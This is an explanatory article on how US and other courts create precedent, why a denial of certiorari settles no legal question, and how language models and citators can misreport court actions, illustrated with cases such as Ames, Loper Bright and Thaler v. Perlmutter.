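# How language models handle unsettled law and distinguish denial of review from precedent

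## Courts, precedent and language models: the basics

In the United States, as in other common-law countries, judges make part of the law by deciding cases. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must follow or may weigh. Much of what courts do creates no precedent. The US Supreme Court, for instance, chooses most of the cases it hears, and when it declines to hear a case, it normally decides nothing about the law. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer legal questions for lawyers and for people who have no lawyer. To answer well, they need to distinguish decisions that settle a legal question from court actions that leave it open.

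### One lawsuit, three courts

The federal system has three main levels. According to U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*, the judiciary's own guide, 94 district courts find the facts of a dispute and apply the law to them, 13 courts of appeals check whether the court below applied the law correctly, and the Supreme Court sits at the top. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region, called a circuit. (The states run their own courts alongside these, and each state's highest court has the last word on that state's law.)

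Marlean Ames worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services, which confines young offenders. In 2019 the department passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her, which cut her pay from $47.22 an hour to $28.40. A gay woman later got the promotion and a gay man got Ames's old post. Ames, who is heterosexual, sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Her lawyers' *Application for Extension of Time to File a Petition for a Writ* (Gilbert and Wang, 2024) attaches the lower courts' rulings, which show how the case moved up through the courts.

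The district court in Columbus ruled for the department without a trial. For decades, the Sixth Circuit, the court of appeals for the region, had required plaintiffs from a majority group to also show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority, and Ames had no such evidence. The district court's ruling bound only Ames and the department. The Supreme Court stated in a footnote in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision is not binding precedent in another district, in the same district, or "even upon the same judge in a different case".

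Ames appealed, and in December 2023 a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit affirmed the ruling against her, although the judges thought the first stage of her claim would have been "easy to make" without the extra requirement. One of them, Judge Raymond Kethledge, wrote separately that the requirement had no basis in the statute. He applied it anyway, writing, "Our panel is bound to apply this rule here". Earlier panels of the same court had adopted the rule, and a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier panel's published decision.

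Unlike the trial judge's decision, the Sixth Circuit's decision bound every federal district court in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, as well as later panels of the Sixth Circuit, but it did not bind courts elsewhere. By Gilbert and Wang's count, five circuits applied the background-circumstances rule, two had rejected it and five had done neither. Evidence that failed in Columbus would have passed this stage in Philadelphia, which is in one of the two circuits that had rejected the rule. Lawyers call this kind of disagreement a circuit split.

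The Supreme Court took the case, and on June 5, 2025 all nine justices agreed that the rule fits neither the text of Title VII nor the Court's precedents, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Every federal court must follow that decision, and so must state courts when they apply Title VII. The justices cancelled the judgment against Ames and sent her case back to the lower courts without finding that the department had discriminated, so she had still not won her lawsuit.

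### What binds, and what can undo it

*Stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided", is the practice of following earlier decisions. Murrill (2018), in *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*, distinguishes vertical stare decisis, which requires a court to strictly follow the courts above it, from horizontal stare decisis, under which a court follows its own past decisions less strictly. The Supreme Court will depart from one of its own decisions if it finds a "special justification" or at least "strong grounds".

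A precedent is binding on a court that must follow it and persuasive for a court that may consider it but decide differently. In early 2024, a federal trial judge in Ohio had to apply the background-circumstances rule. A federal trial judge in New York, where the court of appeals had expressly left the question open, could read the opinions on both sides and adopt whichever seemed better reasoned.

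The binding part of a decision is its holding, which is what the court needed to decide to reach its result. The holding in *Ames* is that Title VII does not let courts demand extra evidence from members of majority groups. A side remark, or dictum, does not bind, because the court could have left it out without changing the result. Separate opinions by individual judges do not bind either. In *Ames*, the Court left its general three-step test for discrimination claims in place. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a separate opinion that the test has no basis in the statute and that he would consider overruling it in a suitable case, as Amy Howe reported for SCOTUSblog.

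A dispute over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, shows why the difference between holding and dictum matters. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid the president to fire FTC commissioners without cause. In later cases about other agencies, the Court remarked that part of the reasoning in *Humphrey's* had not "withstood the test of time". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) classes such remarks as "nonbinding dicta". In 2025, President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without citing any cause, and she sued. The trial court considered itself bound by *Humphrey's* and ordered that she stay in her post. The court of appeals refused to suspend the order for the same reason. Both courts could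 see which way the justices were leaning, but they had to follow the old holding over the newer remarks.

Kozel observes in *The Scope of Precedent* that lower federal courts regularly follow the Supreme Court's broad pronouncements, including ones that the classic distinction between holdings and dicta would treat as dispensable. A later court may therefore follow a statement even if it is formally dictum.

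A decision can lose its force by being overruled or vacated, and people often confuse the two. A court overrules a decision when it rejects the rule of an earlier, separate case. The Supreme Court did this to *Humphrey's Executor* on June 29, 2026, when it ruled against Slaughter. A court vacates a ruling when it cancels it in the case under review. In *Camreta*, for example, the Supreme Court vacated an appeals court's ruling that officers need a warrant or a parent's consent to interview children who may have suffered abuse. That ruling then had no "legal effect", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case* (2011).

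In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court both overruled a precedent and vacated two appeals court judgments. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Two courts of appeals upheld the rule by applying *Chevron* (1984), which told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The justices overruled *Chevron* but left in force earlier decisions that had used it to find particular agency actions lawful, including the result in *Chevron* itself. The statement "*Chevron* is no longer good law" is therefore true only of its method.

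### Why lawyers need citators

The text of *Humphrey's Executor* is the same today as when the justices published it in 1935. It doesn't show that the case has been overruled, because the overruling is in a separate document written 91 years later. A decision is still good law if no court or legislature has overruled, vacated or replaced it. The only way to find out is to search everything published later that cites it.

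A citator is a database that does this searching in advance. Traditionally, publishers employ lawyers to read the thousands of new decisions issued across the country each day and record what each one does to the cases it cites. Gao, in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, describes an attempt by the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, to do the same with language models. The software first locates every mention of an earlier case, which is harder than it sounds because a judge may write "*Miranda v. Arizona*" once and "*Miranda*" or "*id.*" after that. It then passes the six sentences on either side of the mention to a model, noting whether they come from the majority opinion or a dissent, and the model classifies how the decision treats the earlier case. In a first trial on about 1,000 examples, using models that newer ones have since replaced, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified more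 than 90% of the Supreme Court's overrulings of its own cases.

That trial covered the easiest kind of treatment to define. Murrill, citing the legal scholar Michael Gerhardt, writes that the Court can also overrule a case silently or narrow it until almost nothing remains. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority found that later cases had left almost nothing of *Humphrey's*, then used a conditional sentence to expressly overrule whatever might remain. A citator that labels cases only "good" or "bad" would leave out most of these distinctions.

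### How a language model produces a legal answer

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, which may include court opinions, news, textbooks and web forums, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word or fragment of a word well. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing them. When a user asks whether the president can fire an FTC commissioner, the program calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation, without consulting a law report or a citator.

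The model answers from patterns it learned in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, compares this to taking a closed-book exam. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, a model will very probably give 1954, because so many texts repeat it. The training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can then give a wrong year that sounds just as plausible.

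Training text also has an end date, called the training cutoff. A model whose text stops in May 2026 has been trained on nine decades of opinions and commentary that treat *Humphrey's Executor* as law, and on much speculation that the Court was about to overrule it, but on nothing about the decision of June 29. Without access to newer sources, its answer can at best include a warning that the case was pending. A model with a later cutoff has a better chance of describing the current law correctly, though the older material will probably outweigh the newer for years.

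Developers therefore often give the model documents to work from. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, has two steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A search system takes the user's question and selects a handful of relevant documents from a large collection, such as a database of court opinions.
2. **Generation.** The system places those documents in front of the model together with the question, and the model writes an answer that can draw on both.

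A language model with retrieval can look things up in a collection of documents before it answers. If asked what year *Brown* was decided, the system finds the case and gives the date. It can also use material from after the model's training cutoff, as long as someone keeps the collection up to date.

Law makes both steps harder than this example suggests. As Magesh and colleagues explain, most search systems rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question, while a lawyer also cares about the court, the date and what happened to the case afterwards. *Humphrey's Executor* closely matches a question about firing FTC commissioners, but that match doesn't establish that the case is still good law. The model may also rely on its training when the retrieved text contradicts it. If a question is new or disputed, the collection may not contain a document that answers it. One tool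 that Magesh and colleagues tested, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

### Two ways to misreport a court

The fishing companies in *Loper Bright* asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the fisheries statute allowed the government to charge them for observers, and whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*. The justices agreed to hear only the second question.

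If a news story or a chatbot had announced at that point that the Supreme Court had approved the observer fees, it would have made the first mistake, which is to report a refusal to hear a case, or here one question in a case, as a ruling on it. The justices had declined to consider the fees and had expressed no view on them.

The second mistake is to report an open question as closed. In its final decision in 2024, the Supreme Court threw out both judgments against the fishing companies and told the lower courts to read the statute again without *Chevron*. It did not strike down the fishing fees, though it would have been easy to report that it had, since the companies won. A trial judge in one of the two cases reread the statute and upheld the rule, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld*. The other case went back to the court of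 appeals in Washington. While it was there, the fisheries agency itself moved to rescind the fees, according to *Update from Loper Bright*, an account by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group.

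## What it means when a court refuses to hear a case

The Supreme Court agreed to hear one of the fishing companies' two questions in *Loper Bright*, but it declines most cases entirely. Someone who has lost in a federal court of appeals, or in a state's highest court on a point of federal law, can petition for a writ of certiorari, an order calling the case up for review. The Court grants about one petition in a hundred. Congress has left the choice to the justices, and *Certiorari Transparency* (Klein and Smith, 2026) describes their discretion as near-complete.

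Cordray and Cordray, in *Strategy in Supreme Court Case Selection*, describe how the Court chose its cases in 2008. About 7,000 petitions arrived each term, and law clerks summarized many of them for the justices. If no justice put a petition on the list for discussion, the Court denied it. The justices voted on the rest in a private conference. Accepting a case takes four of the nine votes, which lawyers call the rule of four. Winning a case before a full bench takes five, so four justices can vote to hear a case and then be outvoted on the result.

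The Court's Rule 10 lists the kinds of reasons that favor review but doesn't bind the justices to them. The main one is a conflict between lower courts, which *Certiorari in Important Cases* describes as the dominant standard in practice. Under the rule, the Court rarely takes a case just because the lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated legal rule. A justice can therefore think a ruling is mistaken and still see no reason to review it.

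When the Supreme Court denies a petition, it usually gives no reasons or vote count. In its *Order List* (2026) for March 11, for example, the Court rejects a Texas death row prisoner's petition with the sentence "The petition for a writ of certiorari is denied."

### Frankfurter's argument

The best-known explanation of what it means when the Supreme Court refuses to hear a case comes from *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show*. Baltimore stations had broadcast reports about Eugene James while he was in custody on a murder charge, and a local criminal court fined the broadcasters for contempt. Maryland's highest court reversed because it read the Supreme Court's decisions on press freedom as protecting the broadcasts. The state argued that this was a misreading that only the Supreme Court could correct. The Court declined to hear the case on January 9, 1950.

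Justice Felix Frankfurter attached an opinion of his own to the denial. His argument runs as follows:

1. Review takes four votes, so a denial shows only that fewer than four justices wanted it.
2. Justices vote against review for many reasons, and those who vote the same way may have different ones. Some reasons are technical. The petition may be late, the judgment below may not be final, or the state court's decision may also rest on state law, which the Supreme Court has no power to review. Other reasons are practical. The record may be unclear, or the justices may want more lower courts to work on the question first.
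3. The Court does not state its reasons, and it lacks the time to do so. In the three preceding terms it had decided 260, 217 and 224 cases on their merits and denied 1,260, 1,105 and 1,189 petitions.
4. The public record does not reveal the votes either. If one justice notes a dissent, others may have wanted review as well and kept quiet about it.

Frankfurter concluded that a denial carries "no implication whatever" about the Court's views on the merits. The denial in the Baltimore case supported neither the Maryland judges who had ruled for the broadcasters nor the one who had dissented.

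Frankfurter wrote only for himself, so his opinion is not a holding, but the rule does not depend on it. In a memorandum later that year, he quoted *United States v. Carver* (1923), in which the Court itself had stated that a denial "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case". In a 1962 memorandum that one colleague joined, the Chief Justice added that a denial does not necessarily stop a state prisoner from seeking relief in another proceeding. In 1978, Justice John Paul Stevens reprinted most of Frankfurter's explanation and applied it to a tax case. No two circuits disagreed on the tax question, and he considered that "plainly a sufficient reason" to deny review, whatever the right answer was.

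A lawsuit from Frankfurter's time shows that the Court can refuse to hear a party's case and later rule for that party. After an airliner crashed in Utah, a Chicago bank sued the airline in federal court in Illinois on behalf of a dead passenger's estate. The airline relied on an Illinois statute that barred suits in Illinois over deaths in other states if the family could sue where the death happened. The bank asked the Supreme Court to step in before the court of appeals had ruled, and the Court refused. Later that term, in *Hughes v. Fetter* (1951), the justices held by five votes to four that Wisconsin could not bar a very similar suit from its courts. Harper and Etherington (1951), in *What the Supreme Court Did Not Do During the 1950 Term*, suspected that the justices had refused the bank's request only because it had tried to bypass the court of appeals. The bank went back to the court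 of appeals, lost, petitioned the Supreme Court again and won there in 1952.

Harper and Etherington also argued from the episode that the Court could have explained its first refusal in a few sentences, and they did not accept that this would have taken too long. Their objection weakens Frankfurter's defense of the Court's silence, but it doesn't affect his conclusion, because as long as the Court stays silent, nobody outside can tell whether it refused a case on procedural grounds or because it agreed with the court below.

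### Is a denial weak evidence?

Frankfurter's premises imply that nobody can deduce the justices' views from a denial, but a denial may still be some evidence of those views. Justice Robert Jackson pressed this objection in *Brown v. Allen* (1953). State prisoners had asked a federal trial court to free them after the Supreme Court declined to review their convictions, and the justices disagreed about how much weight the trial judge should give that refusal. "Some say denial means nothing, others say it means nothing much," Jackson wrote, and neither position satisfied him. A petition fails only if at least six justices withhold their votes, a larger majority than many full decisions attract. Some justices had also begun to note their dissents from denials, and Jackson doubted that lawyers and lower judges would believe those justices were taking the trouble to signal "a meaningless division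 of opinion about a meaningless act".

Jackson separated a denial's effect on other cases from its effect on the case itself. For other cases, he agreed with Frankfurter that a denial "creates no precedent" and should carry no weight. For the parties, the judgment below stands. Jackson wanted lower federal courts to respect that finality and, with narrow exceptions, stop rehearing claims from prisoners whom the Supreme Court had turned away. Most of his colleagues sided with Frankfurter on that point. In the 1978 tax case, the dissenters answered Stevens in a footnote citing Jackson's opinion. A year later, the law professor Peter Linzer argued in *The Meaning of Certiorari Denials* that a denial often gives an imperfect indication of what the justices think.

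Invented numbers help to show how much a denial could reveal. Suppose an observer starts with a 40% chance that the Court disagrees with a ruling, meaning that a majority would reverse it after a full hearing. Suppose also that the Court grants review in 2% of the cases where it disagrees with the ruling and in 0.5% of those where it agrees. Then, out of 1,000 such cases:

- The Court disagrees with 400 rulings. It reviews 8 of them and denies review in 392.
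- The Court agrees with 600 rulings. It reviews 3 of them and denies review in 597.

That makes 989 denials, and the Court disagrees with the ruling below in 392 of them. In the notation of probability theory:

P(disagrees | denial) = (0.40 × 0.98) / (0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.995) ≈ 0.396

The denial lowers the observer's estimate of the chance that the Court disagrees with the ruling from 40% to about 39.6%. This is weak evidence because a denial was nearly certain either way. The Court denies review in 98% of cases where it disagrees with the ruling and 99.5% of cases where it agrees. A grant would be much more informative. The Court disagrees with the ruling in 8 of the 11 cases it takes, so a grant would raise the estimate from 40% to about 73%.

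The result depends on how likely review was to begin with. Cordray and Cordray report that the Court took more than half of the petitions filed by the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, but only about 3% of those from other parties who paid the filing fee. The chances of review in the table below are again invented, but those in the last two rows produce overall rates of 3% and 54%. The observer starts at 40% in every row.

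| Petition | Chance of review if the Court disagrees with the ruling | Chance of review if it agrees | Chance that it disagrees, after a denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical petition | 2% | 0.5% | 39.6% |
| Paid petition from a private party | 6% | 1% | 38.8% |
| Petition from the Solicitor General | 75% | 40% | 21.7% |

Frankfurter's statement that a denial carries "no implication whatever" is very nearly true of a typical petition, but too strong for the few petitions the Court would normally accept. Refusing one of those is surprising, so an observer can reasonably learn something from it.

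All three rows assume that justices are more willing to review rulings they dislike. Some evidence supports this. Cordray and Cordray used the private papers of Justices Blackmun, Brennan and Marshall to compare votes on review with votes on the merits. Justices who tended to agree on the merits also tended to vote together on review, though less consistently. But more than a quarter of the cases that the justices unanimously agreed to hear were decided five to four, which means many justices must have voted to hear a case they were likely to lose. More than a third of the cases that got only the minimum four votes for review were decided unanimously. These data cover only cases the Court heard, so they can't show directly what the justices thought of the rulings they left alone.

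Strategic voting makes a denial even harder to interpret. In *Deciding to Decide*, Perry draws on his interviews at the Court to describe "defensive denials", in which a justice thinks a case deserves review but votes against it because they expect to dislike the result. A justice who thinks the ruling below is wrong may prefer to leave it in place in one circuit rather than risk the Court extending it to the whole country. That vote looks the same as one from a colleague who thinks the ruling is right. Palmer, Montgomery and colleagues, in *A Rule of Four?*, note that the justices openly acknowledge the practice. According to FindLaw, Frankfurter believed that several of his colleagues often cast defensive denials.

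Denials would be easier to interpret if the Court were more open. SCOTUSblog's *What you can learn from opinions regarding the denial of certiorari* points out that justices who voted for a failed petition almost never make that public. Klein and Smith propose that the Court publish its decisions on whether to take cases. If it published the votes, observers could at least distinguish a petition that failed by one vote from one that no justice supported. Stevens opposed that kind of disclosure in 1978 because he thought secrecy helped the justices speak frankly.

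People could reasonably read the Supreme Court's denials of review on October 6, 2014 as a hint. Blackman (2014) recounts in *Sutton on Denial of Certiorari in the SSM Appeals* that the Court denied petitions in 1,575 cases that day, including seven from three circuits that had recognized a constitutional right to same-sex marriage. The denials let those rulings take effect. By Vladeck's count, same-sex marriage became legal in 18 states through denials of review, and in only 13 through the Court's own ruling in *Obergefell v. Hodges* the following June. Arizona's attorney general concluded that, after the denials, a further appeal would break the rule against frivolous filings. Blackman thought that went too far, but he agreed that the Court had signaled something.

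A month after the denials, the Sixth Circuit ruled on the marriage bans of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for the majority, acknowledged that the denials might show where the justices were heading, but he held that they did not settle the question and upheld the bans. The Supreme Court reversed him in *Obergefell*, so those who had read the denials as a sign that it would strike down such bans were correct. Sutton was still right that the denials did not bind him, because even an accurate prediction of how the Supreme Court will rule is not a precedent. The judges in the *Slaughter* case followed the same principle when they applied *Humphrey's Executor* while the justices were visibly turning against it.

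### A worked case: *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. The case was about "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture produced by an AI system that computer scientist Stephen Thaler built and named the Creativity Machine. He applied to register a copyright, listing the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the work. Thaler later told the law firm Mayer Brown that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the image.

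The court of appeals held that the Copyright Act requires the author of a work to be a human being "in the first instance". The statute does not define "author", so the judges looked at how the rest of it uses the word. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property. It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. Where the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The judges did not think that every author must have each of these attributes, but they concluded that the statute as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

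The court also listed what it was not deciding. It did not reach the Copyright Office's argument that the Constitution itself requires a human author, because the statute was enough to settle the case. Nor did it reach Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, since he had failed to raise it before the Copyright Office. The court added that its rule does not prevent copyright in works made using AI, provided that the author is a person. People disagree about how much of a work that person must contribute, but that question was not at issue because Thaler had claimed no human contribution.

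Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2025. The docket in SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* shows that the government first waived its right to respond and that the Court then requested a response. A single justice can prompt such a request, so at least one probably wanted to hear more. According to Chauvet and Fisher's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026), the government replied that the Copyright Act presupposes a human author and that any change was up to Congress. On March 2, 2026, the Court denied the petition without comment.

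Nobody outside the Court knows why it declined to hear Thaler's case. The justices may have thought the D.C. Circuit was right, but a justice who doubted the human-authorship rule also had ordinary reasons to vote no. No court of appeals had gone the other way, and Thaler had lost the chance to argue that he was the author. A later case about an image a person had made with AI would let the Court consider more of the problem at once.

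For Thaler, the denial left the judgment in place, as Jackson described. Schneider's *The Final Word?* (2026) observes that Thaler has exhausted his appeals, although other people may still bring cases on the subject. The D.C. Circuit's holding has bound later panels of that court and the federal trial court in Washington since March 2025, and the denial did not extend it to anyone new. People often assume that a denial does this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Always remember* describes a plaintiff who called a Seventh Circuit decision "the law of the land" because the Supreme Court had declined to review it, and a judge who replied that first-year law students should know better.

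Other circuits have their own precedents on the question. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in 2011 that copyrightable works must have human authors, so its trial courts must follow that rule regardless of what happened to Thaler. The Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, strongly implied the same when it ruled that a monkey could not sue over copyright in its own photographs. A federal judge in Colorado may find all of this persuasive but does not have to follow it.

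An artist in Colorado will notice little difference in practice, because the Copyright Office handles applications from the whole country and has formally required a human author since 1973. Chauvet and Fisher write that the denial "solidifies" the prevailing interpretation, at least for now, but warn that it does not endorse the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. "Solidifies" fairly describes the practical position, since the Office has no reason to change course. It would overstate the legal effect, because the March 2 denial did not change which precedents bind which courts.

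The main question left open is how copyright applies to works made partly with AI. The U.S. Copyright Office gives its view in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), the agency considers prompts alone not enough for copyright, because they work as instructions and today's systems give the user too little control over the result. Mayer Brown adds that neither the agency nor the courts have set a clear threshold for how much a person must contribute.

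A case in Colorado may help to draw the line between AI-assisted art that can be copyrighted and art that can't. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney, and the picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. He has asked the court to rule in his favor without a trial, arguing that the Office applied the wrong legal standard. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asks the court to rule for the Office instead. The court had not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the dispute in July 2026. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular cartoon character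 that someone made with only seven prompts. Neither the D.C. Circuit's ruling nor the denial of review settles who, if anyone, owns the character.

An accurate report of *Thaler* can differ only slightly from an inaccurate one. The headline of Webber's article for marketers, *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned* (2026), contains the first mistake in this table.

| True | False |
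| --- | --- |
| The Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. | The Supreme Court ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. |
| The D.C. Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in Washington, and courts elsewhere may find it persuasive. | The denial made the D.C. Circuit's ruling binding across the country. |
| A picture whose only author is a machine cannot have a copyright under the D.C. Circuit's ruling. | A picture that someone made with the help of AI cannot have a copyright under the D.C. Circuit's ruling. |

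### Courts whose refusals can carry legal weight

Everything so far concerns petitions for certiorari in the US Supreme Court. Some of that Court's other short orders decide the merits, such as a summary affirmance, which upholds a judgment without a full hearing. In other courts, a refusal to hear an appeal can make law.

The Supreme Court of India can grant "special leave" to appeal from almost any court or tribunal in the country, and it receives tens of thousands of requests a year. In *Kunhayammed v. State of Kerala* (2000), it explained that when it dismisses a request without giving reasons, it has only decided not to allow an appeal. The dismissal declares no law and gives the decision below no new authority. If the Court does give reasons, any statement of law in them counts as law declared by the Supreme Court, which Article 141 of the Constitution makes binding on every court in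 India. The Court's other findings bind the parties and the court below.

A lawyer reading an Indian dismissal therefore has to check whether the order gives reasons. The word "Dismissed" on its own creates no precedent. An order that gives a legal reason, such as that a tax statute does not cover a certain kind of income, can create one, even though the Court never agreed to hear the appeal. Frankfurter's argument fits only dismissals without stated reasons.

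Texas puts the distinction into a single word. In civil cases, the Texas Rules of Appellate Procedure give the state's Supreme Court two ways to turn away a petition that it has considered:

- **"Denied"** means that the justices are not satisfied that the court of appeals stated the law correctly in every respect, but see no error that requires reversal or is important enough to correct.
- **"Refused"** means that the justices consider both the judgment and the legal principles in the opinion correct. The opinion then has the same precedential value as one of the Texas Supreme Court's own.

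Until 1997, parties in Texas applied for a "writ of error" instead of filing a petition for review, so older citations have "writ refused" where newer ones have "petition refused". Many older citations have "writ refused n.r.e.", short for "no reversible error", which meant that the state's highest civil court left the result in place without approving the reasoning. Omitting "n.r.e." makes an ordinary appeals court opinion look as if it has the high court's authority. Texas lawyers include these labels in citations to show how much authority an opinion has.

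Criminal cases in Texas go to a different high court, the Court of Criminal Appeals, which also marks the petitions it turns away as "refused". Its refusals don't signal approval, and it held in *Sheffield v. State* (1983) that they have no precedential value. The rule that a denial means nothing therefore applies only to particular courts, and in Texas the effect of "refused" depends on whether the case was civil or criminal.

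## Outcomes that fall between a refusal and a full ruling

The US Supreme Court has nothing like the Texas labels. Some of its short orders bind every lower court in the country and others affect only the parties, and a reader often can't tell which from the wording. "Affirmed" can mean that the justices agreed with the lower court's result, or that they split evenly and set no precedent.

### One-line orders that bind

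A summary affirmance upholds a lower court's decision without oral argument or a full opinion. The Supreme Court uses it mostly in cases it must decide because Congress has given the losing side a right to appeal directly to the justices. Today those are mainly redistricting cases. Before 1988 there were many more, and the Court dismissed many of them "for want of a substantial federal question", meaning that the federal argument was too weak to deserve a hearing. Because the Court had to decide these appeals, both kinds of order count as rulings on the merits.

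*Hicks v. Miranda* (1975) made explicit that when the Supreme Court dismisses a case for want of a substantial federal question, lower courts must follow that decision until the Court tells them otherwise. Police in Orange County, California, had seized copies of the film *Deep Throat* from a cinema, and a panel of three federal trial judges struck down the state's obscenity statute. A few weeks later, in a different case, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the same statute on that ground. The trial judges did not think the dismissal bound them and stood by their ruling, but the justices held that they had to follow it.

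Two years later, *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977) limited what lower courts may infer from a summary affirmance. Bruce Bradley wanted to run for the US Senate in Maryland as an independent, and state law required him to submit his signatures months before the election. A three-judge court struck down the deadline because the Supreme Court had summarily affirmed a decision against an early deadline in Pennsylvania. The justices vacated the ruling. They had approved only the result in the Pennsylvania case, not its reasoning, and Pennsylvania had also given candidates only 21 days to collect signatures, while Maryland had no such limit. A summary affirmance binds lower courts only on "the precise issues presented and necessarily decided". To identify those issues, a lawyer has to read the appeal papers, list the losing side's arguments and work out which ones the Court had to reject.

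These rules gave Judge Sutton a reason to uphold the marriage bans in 2014 that did not depend on that October's denials. In 1972, the Court had dismissed an appeal by two Minnesota men who had been refused a marriage license, again for want of a substantial federal question. Sutton considered that one-sentence order binding on his court. Other circuits had struck down such bans despite the order, because *Hicks* makes an exception when later "doctrinal developments" have made the question substantial. The Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *Obergefell* by expressly overruling the 1972 order.

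### Ties, returned cases and abandoned ones

When one justice sits out a case, the other eight can split evenly, which leaves the lower court's judgment in place. This happened on May 22, 2025, in a dispute over St. Isidore of Seville, a Catholic online school that wanted to become the country's first publicly funded religious charter school. Oklahoma's highest court had ruled that the state's contract with the school violated both state law and the First Amendment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took no part, and the Supreme Court wrote only that an equally divided Court affirmed the judgment. It did not disclose how each justice voted.

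The Supreme Court's tie set no precedent, but it ended the case, so St. Isidore could not open as a charter school. Oklahoma's courts must still follow their own high court's ruling, but a religious school in another state can bring the same constitutional claim and may win.

The Court also commonly grants a petition, vacates the judgment and sends the case back for reconsideration, all in one short order. Lawyers call this a GVR, for "grant, vacate and remand". The Court typically issues one when it has just decided a related case that the lower court had no chance to consider. The lower court's decision loses its force, but the justices have not found it wrong. In *Lawrence v. Chater* (1996), they explained that they need only see a reasonable probability that the lower court would now reject a premise of its decision.

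A lower court can reach the same result again after the Supreme Court vacates its ruling. Barronelle Stutzman, a florist in Washington State, refused to make arrangements for a same-sex wedding, and the state's highest court ruled against her in 2017. In 2018, the Supreme Court vacated that ruling and told the Washington court to reconsider it in light of *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, which it had just decided in favor of a Colorado baker. A hasty reader might have reported that order as a victory for Stutzman, but the Washington court unanimously ruled against her again in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2021.

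The justices also sometimes agree to hear a case and later dismiss it "as improvidently granted", which has the same legal effect as denying the petition. They did this in *Labcorp v. Davis* on June 5, 2025, the same day they decided *Ames*. Blind patients had sued a chain of medical laboratories because they could not use its touchscreen check-in kiosks, and the Court had agreed to decide whether a class action for damages may include people who suffered no injury. Five weeks after oral argument, the Court dismissed the case without giving a reason. The patients kept their class action, and the legal question stayed open. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented because he wanted to decide the question.

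### Full decisions with limited reach

A case can go through briefing, argument and a vote without producing a majority opinion. Suppose five justices vote to reverse, three for one reason and two for another. The parties have their result, but lower courts need to know which reason to follow. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), they are to take the position of the justices who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds".

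In *Marks* itself, the government had prosecuted the defendants for shipping obscene material, including *Deep Throat*. They argued that the law when they shipped it was more lenient than the test the trial judge had used. The leading case then was *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), in which six justices had voted to protect a book without agreeing why. Three of them thought a state could ban a work only if, among other things, it was "utterly without redeeming social value". Two others thought the government could not suppress such books at all. Any book protected under the three justices' test would therefore also have won the other two votes, for a majority of five. The Court treated that test as the holding of *Memoirs* and ruled that the defendants were entitled to it.

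The method depends on one position containing another. If three justices strike down a statute because it restricts speech and two because Congress had no power to pass it, neither reason contains the other, so a judge cannot identify the narrowest one. The Supreme Court agreed to consider this problem in *Hughes v. United States* (2018), then decided the case on another basis.

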